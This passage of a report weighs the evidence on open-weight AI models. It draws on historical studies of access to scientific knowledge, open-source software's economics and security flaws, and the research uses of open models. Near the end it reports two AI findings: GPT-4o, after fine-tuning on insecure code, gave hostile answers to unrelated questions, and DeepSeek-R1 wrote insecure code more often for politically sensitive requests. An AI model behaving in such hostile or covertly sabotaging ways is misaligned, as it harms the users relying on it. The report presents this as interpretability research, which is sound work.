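- Chemists on both sides worked on poison gas, which left less time for publishing. Leaving out chemistry hardly changed the result.
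- More scientists in the dependent fields might have died. Iaria and colleagues collected over 6,500 obituaries and found no sign of this.
- Some fields might have had a bad decade throughout the Allied countries. The result also held when they compared scientists only with others in the same field on the same side, such as American biologists with British ones.

The study separates the effects of losing enemy research and losing friendly foreign research less clearly than it separates the effects of foreign research and research at home. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also published less. Their decline was about half that of scientists who had relied on enemy research, and it could be due to chance. In the main calculation, the difference between the two declines could also be due to chance. A smaller decline would be expected for research from friendly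 countries, because their journals also arrived late during the war.

Scientists who lost access to the most-cited 1 per cent of research saw their output fall about twice as much as those who lost access to the top 3 per cent. They also produced less work that led to a Nobel nomination, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, as "magnetron" did more than 9,000 times. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

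This is strong evidence that cutting scientists off from one another slows discovery. However, the boycott took away conferences and conversations as well as journals, and a published model replaces none of those.

### Secrecy orders on American patents

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if revealing it might harm national defence. By the end of the Second World War the office had issued more than 11,000 such orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. An inventor who received one could not get a patent, tell anyone about the invention without permission, or appeal. He could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

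The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these over one and a half times as often as others, so he could not simply compare secret patents with open ones. He instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. One from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 became public within months. If secrecy holds back follow-on work, the inventions kept secret longest should have led to the least of it, relative to open patents of the same age and type.

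Among firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the difference between open patents filed in those years. The gap was clearest in citations from inventions that came three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause the originals to be forgotten permanently.

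He also used the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont to see what happened to sales. About 10 per cent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents of the period appeared in them. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to government contractors' patents. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted people who needed it, such as military suppliers, and this may have kept some follow-on work going. If so, sharing a dangerous technology with approved users preserves more follow-on work than hiding it from everyone. But the contractors also had public money and a guaranteed customer, so the sharing may not explain the result.

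The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents had not been unusually common in books before 1945, but suddenly became more common from that year. Gross measured the harms of secrecy but not its benefits, since he did not estimate whether hiding the inventions saved lives or shortened the war.

### Cheaper copies of German science books

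In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. According to a summary by Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser for the Cato Institute, each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the book again, and this ended the copyright owner's monopoly. Swiss books in the same subjects kept their copyrights, so they show what would probably have happened to the German books without the programme.

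Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that weaker copyrights on German-language books led scientists to produce more work that cited the books. They followed 283 such books in chemistry and mathematics and counted citations in English from 1920 to 1970, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). Their 2016 draft reported that the books' average price had fallen by 25 per cent.

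In the 2018 version of *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, each 10 per cent cut in a book's price was associated with 43 per cent more citations. Taken literally, two successive cuts would double citations. Wartime shipping problems had probably made the German originals hard to buy at any price, so part of the increase may be due to the books becoming available in America, not to their lower price.

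To check that the books themselves made the difference, Biasi and Moser compared locations and found that citations rose most in places whose libraries had acquired the books. PhDs and patents that drew on the books also rose most in those places, which makes it less likely that scientists were merely adding references to work they would have done anyway. The benefits were especially strong in mathematics, according to an earlier abstract of theirs. Mathematicians need little besides books and time, whereas chemists also need laboratories. Cheaper access to one input helps most when people can afford the others, and a developer with a free model still needs computing power and data.

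### Cell collections and engineered mice

Biologists often cannot build on a paper without the cells or microbes its authors used. They may have to ask a rival, who may refuse or want to be named as a co-author. A biological resource centre solves this problem by storing the materials, checking them and sending them to other researchers for a fee.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied materials that arrived by accident at the largest American centre, the American Type Culture Collection. Some came from smaller collections whose scientist had left, and others from institutions that had run short of money. Each collection moved as a whole, whatever the quality of its items, so nobody had selected the most promising cells for the move.

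MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that Furman and Stern compared 108 papers whose materials had moved to the centre with 108 similar papers whose materials had not. Citations to the first group rose by 57 to 135 per cent after the move, depending on the method. Furman and Stern's 2006 working paper shows that this group already received almost twice as many citations as the other before the move, so comparing the groups only afterwards would have credited the centre with citations that were due to the quality of the research. The increase after the move grew over the years and was smaller for more expensive materials.

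The centre checked biological materials as well as giving researchers access to them. According to one estimate cited in the working paper, over 20 per cent of the cell lines in use were not what scientists believed them to be. Many had become contaminated with fast-growing cancer cells taken from Henrietta Lacks, a patient in Baltimore. Researchers had better reason to trust materials from the centre, and that trust probably led to some of the extra citations. A website that hosts models for anyone to download also stores and distributes them, but it usually does much less checking.

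Long storage also had unplanned benefits. In the late 1960s the biologist Thomas Brock found a microbe living in the hot springs of Yellowstone, and the centre kept samples although they had no obvious use. More than fifteen years later, Kary Mullis thought of a way to copy DNA quickly, but it required something that could survive repeated heating, which his company found in the centre's collection. Open weights can also be kept for uses that nobody has planned.

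Citation counts can exaggerate how much openness benefits science as a whole. Suppose two similar cell lines are equally hard to get, and 100 papers a year use each. If opening one attracts 20 papers that would have used the other, the totals become 120 and 80. The open line now has 50 per cent more citations than the closed one, yet science has produced no additional papers. Studies that also measure researchers' overall output, as Iaria and colleagues did, are less exposed to this problem.

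In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray and colleagues (2016) studied a change in the rules for using and sharing existing genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on mice engineered to develop cancer and on Cre-lox, a technique for switching off a gene in chosen tissues. It asked for a share of the income from later discoveries and restricted how scientists could pass the mice on. In 1998 and 1999, it reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that let academic scientists use and share the mice on much easier terms.

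Murray and colleagues compared papers about these mice with papers about laboratory mice that the agreements did not cover. The newly accessible mice attracted more new users, who explored a wider range of subjects. Scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice afterwards, which is some evidence against the fear that openness reduces the supply. But most of these scientists worked at universities and had public grants, and their careers depended more on publishing than on selling mice, as Dasgupta and David's theory of science would predict.

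### Satellite images and Bell's patents

The American government's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In the 1980s the government handed the sale of the images to a private company, and the price of one image rose to more than $4,000. In 1999 the price fell to about $600, and buyers could also share their copies. The government made the images free in 2008.

Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 publications that used Landsat satellite images, covering almost 3,000 places. They found that easier access increased both the number and the quality of publications. Scientists who began using the images after access improved often studied neglected regions near their homes. Better computers may also have contributed to the growth in publications over this period, so that growth is less persuasive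 evidence than the change in who did the research and where.

Public money also changes the choice between openness and investment. Taxpayers had already paid for the satellites, so giving the images away did not depend on whether a company could earn its money back. Moonshot and Alibaba have no guarantee that they will recover what they spend on their open-weight models.

In January 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones and owned the laboratory where the transistor was invented, settled a monopoly case with the government and had to license almost 8,000 existing patents without charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) compared these patents with other companies' patents of the same age and type that had received similar numbers of citations before the settlement.

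An earlier version of their paper put the increase in follow-on inventions by other companies at 17 per cent over the first five years. All of it came from outside the telephone equipment business. Bell still bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a competitor that could now make a better telephone exchange had hardly anyone to sell it to. Bell remained dominant until the government broke it up in 1984.

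Free patents therefore helped people invent things but did not by themselves loosen Bell's control of its main market. Open weights could work similarly. A start-up might use a free model to build something for farmers or hospitals and still have little chance of competing with a company that controls the software through which most customers reach AI.

The effects of such changes can also take a long time to appear. Iaria and colleagues mention research by Moser and Voena on German patents that the American government opened to domestic firms after the First World War. American inventors patented more as a result, but not until the 1930s.

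### Why two studies of human genes disagree

Two studies of the human genome seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied more than 1,600 genes that the company Celera had sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project reached them. Celera sold access to its database and barred users from sharing the data. Its control lasted two years at most, because the public project sequenced the same genes and put the results online.

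Williams compared genes sequenced by Celera with those the public project had already released. The Celera genes led to about 20 to 30 per cent less research and fewer diagnostic tests, and the difference lasted after the data became free. One explanation is that researchers who had started on a public gene kept working on it because each result gave them ideas for the next experiment.

Bhaven Sampat and Williams then studied patents on human genes in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They found that companies tended to patent genes that were already attracting more research, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would be misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in applications that the Patent Office had turned down. They also used differences in strictness between patent examiners. Applicants have little say over which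 examiner they get, so two similar genes may receive different decisions by luck. Neither method showed that patents had any important effect on later research or products.

The studies can both be right because they compared different things. Williams measured the effect of restricting information, since Celera limited access to the sequence itself by contract. Sampat and Williams measured the effect of adding a legal right to information that people could already see. Patent applicants have to describe their inventions and the Patent Office publishes the descriptions, so anyone could read the sequence of a patented gene. Many of the rejected genes were public too.

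Scientists may also have ignored gene patents, since owners seldom sued universities. Individual patents could still do harm even if the average effect was roughly zero. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from offering tests for them, until the Supreme Court limited such patents in 2013.

For AI, the contrast suggests that withholding a model's weights may reduce follow-on work more than publishing them under a licence with conditions. An API resembles Celera's database, since customers can query it but cannot take the contents away. Kimi K3.1 Pro resembles a patented gene in some respects, because anyone can examine the file but the largest hosting companies need Moonshot's permission to sell access. This is only an analogy, and it would not hold if a developer enforced its licence against ordinary researchers.

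### Who gained most

If openness helps everyone equally, the strongest companies and universities may stay as far ahead as before. Most of the studies found larger effects on people with less money or experience, though those groups differed from study to study.

| Study | What changed | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Iaria and colleagues | Scientists lost foreign research | Scientists who had published more than the median |
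| Gross | Secrecy orders hid inventions | Small firms and firms without government contracts |
| Biasi and Moser | German books became cheaper | Scientists at less affluent institutions |
| MIT News, on Furman and Stern | Cells became easier to obtain | Papers from lesser-known journals |
| Murray and colleagues | Engineered mice became easier to use | Researchers new to those mice |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Satellite images became cheaper | Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions |
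| Watzinger and colleagues | Bell's patents became free | Young and small companies outside telephony |

The entry for Furman and Stern covers which research others used, but not who used it. Citations rose by 116 per cent for papers from lesser-known journals and 70 per cent for papers from leading ones. The rise was probably larger for lesser-known journals because readers needed more reassurance about their results and could now test them for themselves.

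Gross counted a firm as small if it had fewer than 20 patents before 1940. These firms were more likely to stop patenting in a technology after receiving many secrecy orders in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Large firms had other projects to turn to, and some could benefit from secrecy because it held back their competitors too.

Iaria and colleagues seem to contradict the pattern. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half, which they take as a sign that good scientists make more use of the best research. But productive scientists also had more papers to lose. If one scientist publishes two papers a year and another publishes 0.2, and both lose a quarter of their output, the first loses ten times as many papers as the second (0.5 a year compared with 0.05).

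The boycott also took knowledge from people who had been using it, whereas cheap books and images reached people who had been unable to afford them. The studies are therefore compatible, because eminent scientists can lose when access disappears and newcomers can still gain when it becomes cheaper. Cheaper access is closer to what supporters of open weights have in mind, and its effect on newcomers is the best evidence here that small developers would benefit, though only if they can run a model or pay someone else to run it.

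### How far the results apply to open weights

Engineered mice and cell lines are probably the nearest equivalents to a published model. As with a model, many people can use them but few could make them, and an owner can give away copies and still keep the original. The studies of both found more follow-on work after access became easier, and the mice also brought in new researchers and new subjects. Open weights probably have some similar effect.

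The size of the effect is much harder to predict, partly because closed models are usually easier to access than the knowledge in these studies was. An American chemist in 1917 waited well over a year for a German journal, whereas a developer today can get an answer from Claude Fable 5.2 within minutes. Open weights therefore add the most for work that an API cannot support or its supplier forbids.

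Older open models reduce the gain further, because a laboratory that already has Kimi K3.1 Pro gets less from the next release than one with no model. However, Iaria and colleagues found that the best research mattered most, which suggests that having only second-best access could hold researchers back. But they identified the best papers by decades of later citations, and a model can lead a benchmark without proving the most useful to science.

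The studies also provide weak evidence on whether openness reduces funding for new work, because most measured what happened to things that already existed when the rules changed. Bell had already invented the transistor and the German publishers had already printed their books, whereas a company that expects to give away its next model can still decide not to train it.

A rough calculation shows that a large loss of investment would outweigh a moderate benefit from openness. If openness produces 17 per cent more follow-on work from each invention, as in the Bell study, a fall of about 15 per cent in the number of inventions would cancel the gain. If the increase is 57 per cent, the lowest estimate from the cell collections, the number would have to fall by about 36 per cent. These figures count all follow-on work as equally valuable and ignore the value of the inventions themselves.

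Gross comes closest to measuring how inventors respond when they lose the chance to profit. Firms that received many secrecy orders patented less in those technologies for years. But the orders stopped firms from selling their inventions as well as from owning them, whereas Moonshot can sell access to a model it has published. Some firms may also have kept inventing without applying for patents. The secrecy orders therefore only partly support Dean Ball's worry about investment, and the evidence from engineered mice only partly rebuts it.

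None of the studies accounts for harm from misuse. This hardly matters for most of them, since a cheap algebra textbook or a photograph of a forest is unlikely to help anyone cause serious harm. It matters for a model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because a few harmful uses might outweigh thousands of useful papers. Access is also easier to control for biological materials than for model weights, since a resource centre can refuse to send a dangerous microbe to a stranger.

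Papers and patents are also a narrow measure of a healthy society, though they are good evidence about the growth of knowledge. The success of small firms after the Bell settlement is some evidence about shared prosperity, but Watzinger and colleagues counted inventions, not wages or prices. The clearest evidence on the dispersal of power is discouraging, since Bell kept its monopoly for another 28 years.

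AI companies' decisions could provide better evidence. Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max private affected developers who had built on Qwen, but not those who had built on DeepSeek or GLM. Researchers could compare how many new products and papers each group produces over the next few years. They would need to check whether Qwen's developers had simply moved to another open model. If most had moved easily, that would show that little depended on any one company's decision to publish.

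## Open-source software as a precedent

Defenders of open weights point to open-source software more often than to any other precedent, and the July 2026 letter appeals to it too. It resembles open-weight models more closely than engineered mice or telephone patents do, because a program, like a model, is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Economists have tried to estimate the economic value of open-source software, and its security flaws have tested the belief that open code is safe.

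### From a dispute at MIT to most servers

In the early 1980s, companies increasingly sold programs without the source code, the readable text that programmers write. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this kept knowledge from people, and in 1983 he announced GNU, a project to write an operating system that anyone could use, change and share. David Siegel, who later co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, had the office next door. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) recalls insisting that software would advance only if companies controlled their code. Stallman changed Siegel's mind after about two years of argument.

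Stallman also wrote a licence that lets anyone change or sell a program, but requires whoever distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. This made it hard for a company to take shared code and make it proprietary. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began writing Linux, the core of an operating system, in 1991 and adopted the licence for it.

In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, a former Sun administrator who writes as peteridah remembers Linux as something for universities, and thinks it was reasonable to dismiss it while its hardware support was patchy. Banks at the time ran Unix systems that Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard sold with their own hardware. By the early 2000s, cheap Intel machines running Linux were taking business from Sun. Oracle agreed in 2009 to buy the company for about $7.4 billion.

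Apache, an open-source program that sends web pages to browsers, won a similar contest against Netscape's and Microsoft's web servers. The publisher Tim O'Reilly recalls that the two companies packed features into their servers, while Apache's developers kept theirs simple and let anyone add extensions. Apache soon became the most popular server by far. O'Reilly exaggerates when he says this put an end to Microsoft's server, since many websites still ran it in the 2010s.

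Some companies made money directly from open-source software. Red Hat sold support for Linux, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Red Hat's co-founder Bob Young told O'Reilly that the company was really selling customers control. But companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook gained far more, because they could add thousands of machines without paying for an operating system. Amazon, Microsoft and Google then rented out computers running Linux, and became much more powerful than Sun Microsystems had ever been. peteridah concludes that openness moved concentration rather than abolishing it.

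The cloud companies also sold other people's free databases as a service, and some database developers responded by tightening their licences, as MongoDB did in 2018. Moonshot's condition for companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro deals with the same problem.

### How to price something free

In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated that rewriting all widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion if it were done once, and $8.8 trillion if every company had to rewrite the open-source software it used. The second figure depends heavily on assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research.

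Estimates of this kind start from the number of lines of code. The simplest version of the usual formula, known as COCOMO, is:

months of one programmer's work = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above 1 because large programs take more work per line. *Measuring Woody* applied the formula to each package in Debian 3.0, a collection of free software built around Linux, with 105 million lines of code. It estimated that writing the packages would have taken about 26,800 person-years. At a salary of $56,286 a year, multiplied by 2.4 for overheads, that work would have cost $3.6 billion.

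A program of 10,000 lines would take 27 months by this formula and cost about $300,000 at the same pay. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated the value for users by multiplying the cost of rewriting each package by the number of companies using it. If 1,000 companies used the 10,000-line program, its value would be $300 million. They took the numbers of companies from two sources, which The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* describes as a census of open-source code inside companies' products and a dataset of the code on their websites.

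But without the free version, one company would write the program and sell it to the rest, instead of all 1,000 writing their own. At $600 a copy, the users would pay $600,000 in total, which is twice what the seller spent and a five-hundredth of the estimate. Whitacre (2024) makes this objection in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* and points to an appendix where Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou consider such a market. By his reading, their figure there is $177 million. That seems too low to be the true value, because sellers who took in $177 million could not cover the $4.15 billion it costs to write the software.

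The same method would give absurd results for AI. If a model cost $1 billion to train and 10,000 companies ran it, its estimated value would be $10 trillion, even though none of those companies would have trained its own.

Counting lines of code can also understate value. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open* (2024) points out that this method ignores maintenance and work other than programming. A short program may be worth more to its users than a long one. The estimates in the trillions are good evidence that companies reuse a great deal of open-source code, but they don't reliably show how much worse off those companies would be without it.

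### Start-ups and the French circular

Two other studies looked for effects on the wider economy. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) compared countries by their activity on GitHub, the website where most open-source developers share code, measured in commits, or saved changes to a project. The version in Wright's doctoral thesis, which covers up to 207 countries from 2000 to 2016, found that 1 per cent more commits led to 0.2 to 0.4 per cent more new technology companies the following year.

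A country with many good programmers will have both more commits and more start-ups, even if neither causes the other. To get around this problem, Wright and colleagues predicted each country's commits from other factors, much as Audretsch and colleagues did with academic freedom. According to AcaWiki's *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, which summarises the 2020 version, these factors included digital skills, the number of internet users, commits from the country's three largest trading partners, and government policies on open source. But digital skills almost certainly also help people start technology companies without open source, so using them to predict commits cannot isolate its effect. Wright and colleagues say that they "cannot reject a causal interpretation", which is a weaker claim than having shown that open source leads to more start-ups.

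The relationship was also stronger in countries with higher incomes and better-educated people. If the same is true of open weights, free models will help small developers most in places that already have skilled engineers, and will help poor countries less than advocates of open weights hope.

The other study is closer to a natural experiment. In September 2012 the French prime minister told government departments to prefer open-source software when they bought or revised their systems. The aim was to save money. In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, Nagle (2019) compared commits from France with commits from 20 other European countries before and after the order. He also built a "synthetic France" from a weighted mixture of the other countries. Before the order, the synthetic France had 20,659 commits a month and the real one had 20,656.

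France produced at least 50,000 more commits a month than the comparison predicted. Nagle assumed that each commit was a single line of code and used a later version of COCOMO to value the extra commits at about $20 million a year. Italy provided a check because it had passed a similar law a month earlier but then ignored it, and commits from Italy did not rise detectably.

Nagle's estimates for the French economy are much less convincing. He reports a 9 to 18 per cent rise in new technology companies and a 6.6 to 14 per cent rise in computing jobs. To get these figures, he attributed 883 new contributors a year to the order and multiplied that by the number of companies or jobs associated with each contributor. This gives 23 to 42 new companies a year, which is possible, but it also gives 48 to 102 jobs for every new contributor, or 42,000 to 90,000 jobs a year.

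Nagle replies that GitHub records only some of the new contributors, and that start-ups and companies adopting open-source software would hire people too. But France was making other changes at the time. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, began operating around the end of 2012, and the programming school 42 opened in Paris in 2013. The Italian check does not help separate the order's effects from those of these changes, because Nagle applied it only to commits. His direct estimate of the order's effect on companies' use of open-source software was slightly negative and could have been due to chance.

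The order did not end the French state's use of closed software either. Its digital directorate announced only in April 2026 that it would move its workstations from Windows to Linux, according to Castro in *France’s Digital Sovereignty Push Prioritizes Protectionism Over Productivity*.

### Who looks for the bugs

Open-source developers often say that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. Siegel writes that openness "decisively" won the argument over security. Three famous flaws suggest that the security benefit of openness depends on whether anyone examines the code.

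Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. A browser could send a server a short message, and the server would send it back to show that the connection still worked. If a one-letter message was labelled as 64,000 letters long, the server returned the letter along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. A volunteer added the faulty code at the end of 2011 and a colleague approved it. Nobody reported the flaw until the spring of 2014, when researchers at Google and at a Finnish security company found it independently. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies that had relied on it for years quickly agreed to fund it.

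The fix was available the day the flaw became public, but server owners had to install it. The security researcher Robert Graham initially counted about 600,000 vulnerable servers. Two months later, about 300,000 remained, according to a post by Graham cited in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to keep a record of events. If an attacker got a certain line of text into the record, for instance by typing it into a chat window, Log4j would fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it. The vulnerable feature had been in the code since 2013. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, and volunteers published a first fix within weeks.

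Many owners did not know they had Log4j, because their suppliers had put it inside other products. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that developers had built it into millions of systems. One federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, Cybersecurity Dive reported, although attackers exploited it less than experts had predicted. The board expected unpatched copies to remain for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *Cyber Safety Review Board report finds Log4j has become an 'endemic vulnerability'*.

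The flaw in xz, a program for compressing files, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing helpfully in late 2021, and during 2022 the tired volunteer who ran the project started to share control of it. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let its owner into many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after he noticed that logins on his test machine were using too much computing power and traced the cause to xz (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Reading the public source code would not have been enough to find the whole backdoor, because one part appeared only in the packaged files that users downloaded and the rest was hidden in what looked like test data. Freund found the backdoor early, when it had mostly reached very new versions of Linux or ones that update continuously,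 as Linux Compatible reported.

Open code did help Freund once he was suspicious, since he could examine xz without asking anyone. He published his warning about five weeks after the first compromised release. In 2020, Russian hackers put a backdoor into a closed product from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. About nine months passed before a security company discovered it. Two cases prove little, but these count against the idea that closed code would have been safer.

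All three open-source projects had millions of users and only a few maintainers. Free access to the code let others look for flaws but did not fund that work. An open-weight model may have the same problem, and its flaws are harder to see.

### Code and weights compared

Siegel and O'Reilly both think the history of open source applies to AI, but they draw different lessons from it. Siegel stresses knowledge. A generation of engineers learned by reading open code, and he fears that students will learn little from AI systems they cannot examine. He considers open weights only a partial solution, because they are "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain", and says the code and data used to make the model matter most. He wants governments and charities to pay for models that include both.

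O'Reilly thinks people pay too much attention to weights. In his view, open systems succeeded because people could replace one part without asking permission or rebuilding the rest. In AI, those parts include the model, the software that directs it and the connections to outside data. He praises the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic began for connecting models to tools. He also quotes the programmer Addy Osmani, who says the people he works with constantly rewrite the software around a model, but almost none of them alter its weights. Osmani's observation supports O'Reilly's case for open standards, but it also means a small developer can do much of this work with a closed model.

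Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, that the analogy between open-source software and open-weight models fails when it comes to how people improve them. A programmer who found Heartbleed could point to the faulty line, correct it and explain why the correction worked, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. If a model overuses the word "delve", outsiders can guess that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they cannot check without the data. A published model consists almost entirely of files that reviewers cannot read, like the one in which the attacker hid part of the xz backdoor.

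Intel and AMD regularly contribute changes that make Linux work better on their chips, and everyone who uses Linux gets them. Developers made close to 5 billion commits on GitHub in 2025, according to *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Developers have also derived many models from Alibaba's Qwen, but these are mostly separate branches. An improvement in one of them, such as better Swahili, reaches the next Qwen only if Alibaba decides to learn from it. Developers can blend the weights of two related models, but they cannot reliably predict what the mixture will do.

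The difference matters most when a company stops releasing its work openly. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a popular free database, put new versions under a more restrictive licence. Within weeks, former contributors backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle had started Valkey, a free continuation of the old code. The following year, Redis offered an open licence again. By contrast, when Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, developers could go on using the older models, but nobody outside the company could continue the work from where it had stopped.

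Nobel and colleagues make this point about Meta's Llama, arguing that even a brilliant engineer could not have built Llama 3 from Llama 2's weights alone. They overstate it when they say nobody can change a model's basic design without the training data, since researchers have reused the weights of one design to help train another. Such projects still need a lot of computing power. Money can limit independence in software too. Nobel and colleagues note that Google has outsized influence over the web through Chromium, the open-source code behind its own browser, Microsoft's Edge and others.

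Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in that large ones cost much more to run. An old computer with a free copy of Apache could serve a small firm's website for years, while a large model needs expensive chips for every answer. Start-ups that built on Linux could experiment before they had any revenue, but a start-up that wants to run a frontier model needs someone to pay for the chips first. Smaller models cost much less to run.

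Fixes are also easier to deliver for software than for open-weight models, despite the trouble with Heartbleed and Log4j. Many computers install updates automatically, and owners have good reason to accept one that keeps attackers out. A new version of a model may behave differently on tasks that worked before, and a firm that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work, so it may reasonably keep the old one. A fix that makes a model more likely to refuse to help with cyberattacks protects other people from the user, so a criminal who has the old weights gains nothing by installing it.

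## What open models have done for AI research

Nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, so researchers learn about a model by running it, changing it and running it again. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He is a computer scientist at Cornell University who also works for Google DeepMind. Counts of published papers partly support his claim, though many researchers still manage with closed models.

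### Which experiments need the weights

What a researcher needs depends on the question. The table adapts a scheme from Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*

| Question | Is an API enough? | Are weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Can any AI system do this task? | Yes | Yes |
| How well does this model do it, compared with others? | Only if the provider keeps the model fixed and reveals what surrounds it | Yes, unless the model trained on the test questions |
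| What happens inside the model? | No | Often |
| Which training data caused this behaviour? | No | Rarely |

An API also works well for studying how people respond to the AI products they use, and for work whose results people can check themselves, such as mathematical proofs.

Researchers who have a model's weights can see the probability it gives to every possible next word, which helps even with simple tests. In one of Michaelov and colleagues' examples, a woman forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned how objects behave should rate "leaves" above "water", even if neither is its first choice. Suppose it gives "clothes" a probability of 40 per cent, "leaves" 1 per cent and "water" 0.01 per cent. A researcher with the weights can read all three numbers after one run. A researcher using an API that returns only text would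 have to estimate them from repeated answers, and "water" would appear only about once in 10,000. Asking the model which word fits better is a poor substitute, because it also tests how well the model answers questions about language.

Closed AI products usually combine a model with other parts, such as hidden instructions, web search or filters, so a researcher who gets an odd answer cannot tell which part produced it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike avoided this problem by testing the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines. The model wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when requests mentioned nothing political, and 27 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Filters in DeepSeek's online service could not have caused the difference.

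Researchers who want to know why a model misbehaves have to look inside it. Early in 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that it also began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so they did not need the weights to discover this. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did need them for *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which looked for the cause. They retrained a Qwen model until it behaved in a similar way, and recorded the lists of numbers that its layers passed along. Subtracting the average list for ordinary answers from the average for hostile ones gave them a direction, *d*. With *d* scaled to length 1, they could remove it from each list *x* while the model ran:

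x′ = x − (x · d) d

The term x · d measures how far the list x points in the hostile direction d. Removing that component made hostile answers much rarer, even in copies of the model that had learned the behaviour from different data. OpenAI's researchers reported a similar pattern inside GPT-4o that June, but nobody outside the company could repeat the GPT-4o work.

### Why results on closed models expire

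In 2023, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Scores changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June versions, according to Michaelov and colleagues. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test contained only primes. When they added other numbers, the older GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the newer one almost none. Neither version could identify primes, and the scores had changed only because the model's usual answer had changed.

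Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the mistake because OpenAI still offered both versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since withdrawn them, so nobody can repeat the test. Suppose a paper reports a score of 80 per cent on a closed model and a second team gets 55 per cent. Either team may have made an error, or the company may have changed the model. If the old version is gone, nobody can test which explanation is right.

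A provider could solve much of this by keeping dated versions available. Anthropic's promise not to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 2027 helps for about a year, but peer review can take that long. Researchers who keep a copy of an open model avoid the problem, though their results can still vary a little with the hardware, the software and how much the weights are compressed.

Running a large model is expensive, but two shared facilities, one in the United States and one in Europe, let researchers study the internal workings of widely used open models for free. Even so, researchers may not repeat an experiment, because being second to report a result still earns them little credit.

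### How many papers use open models

The largest recent count, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin 2026), searched 21 million scientific articles for those whose authors had studied language models or used them as research instruments. It found 157,446 published between January 2023 and June 2026. Software classified the passages and was right about nine times in ten.

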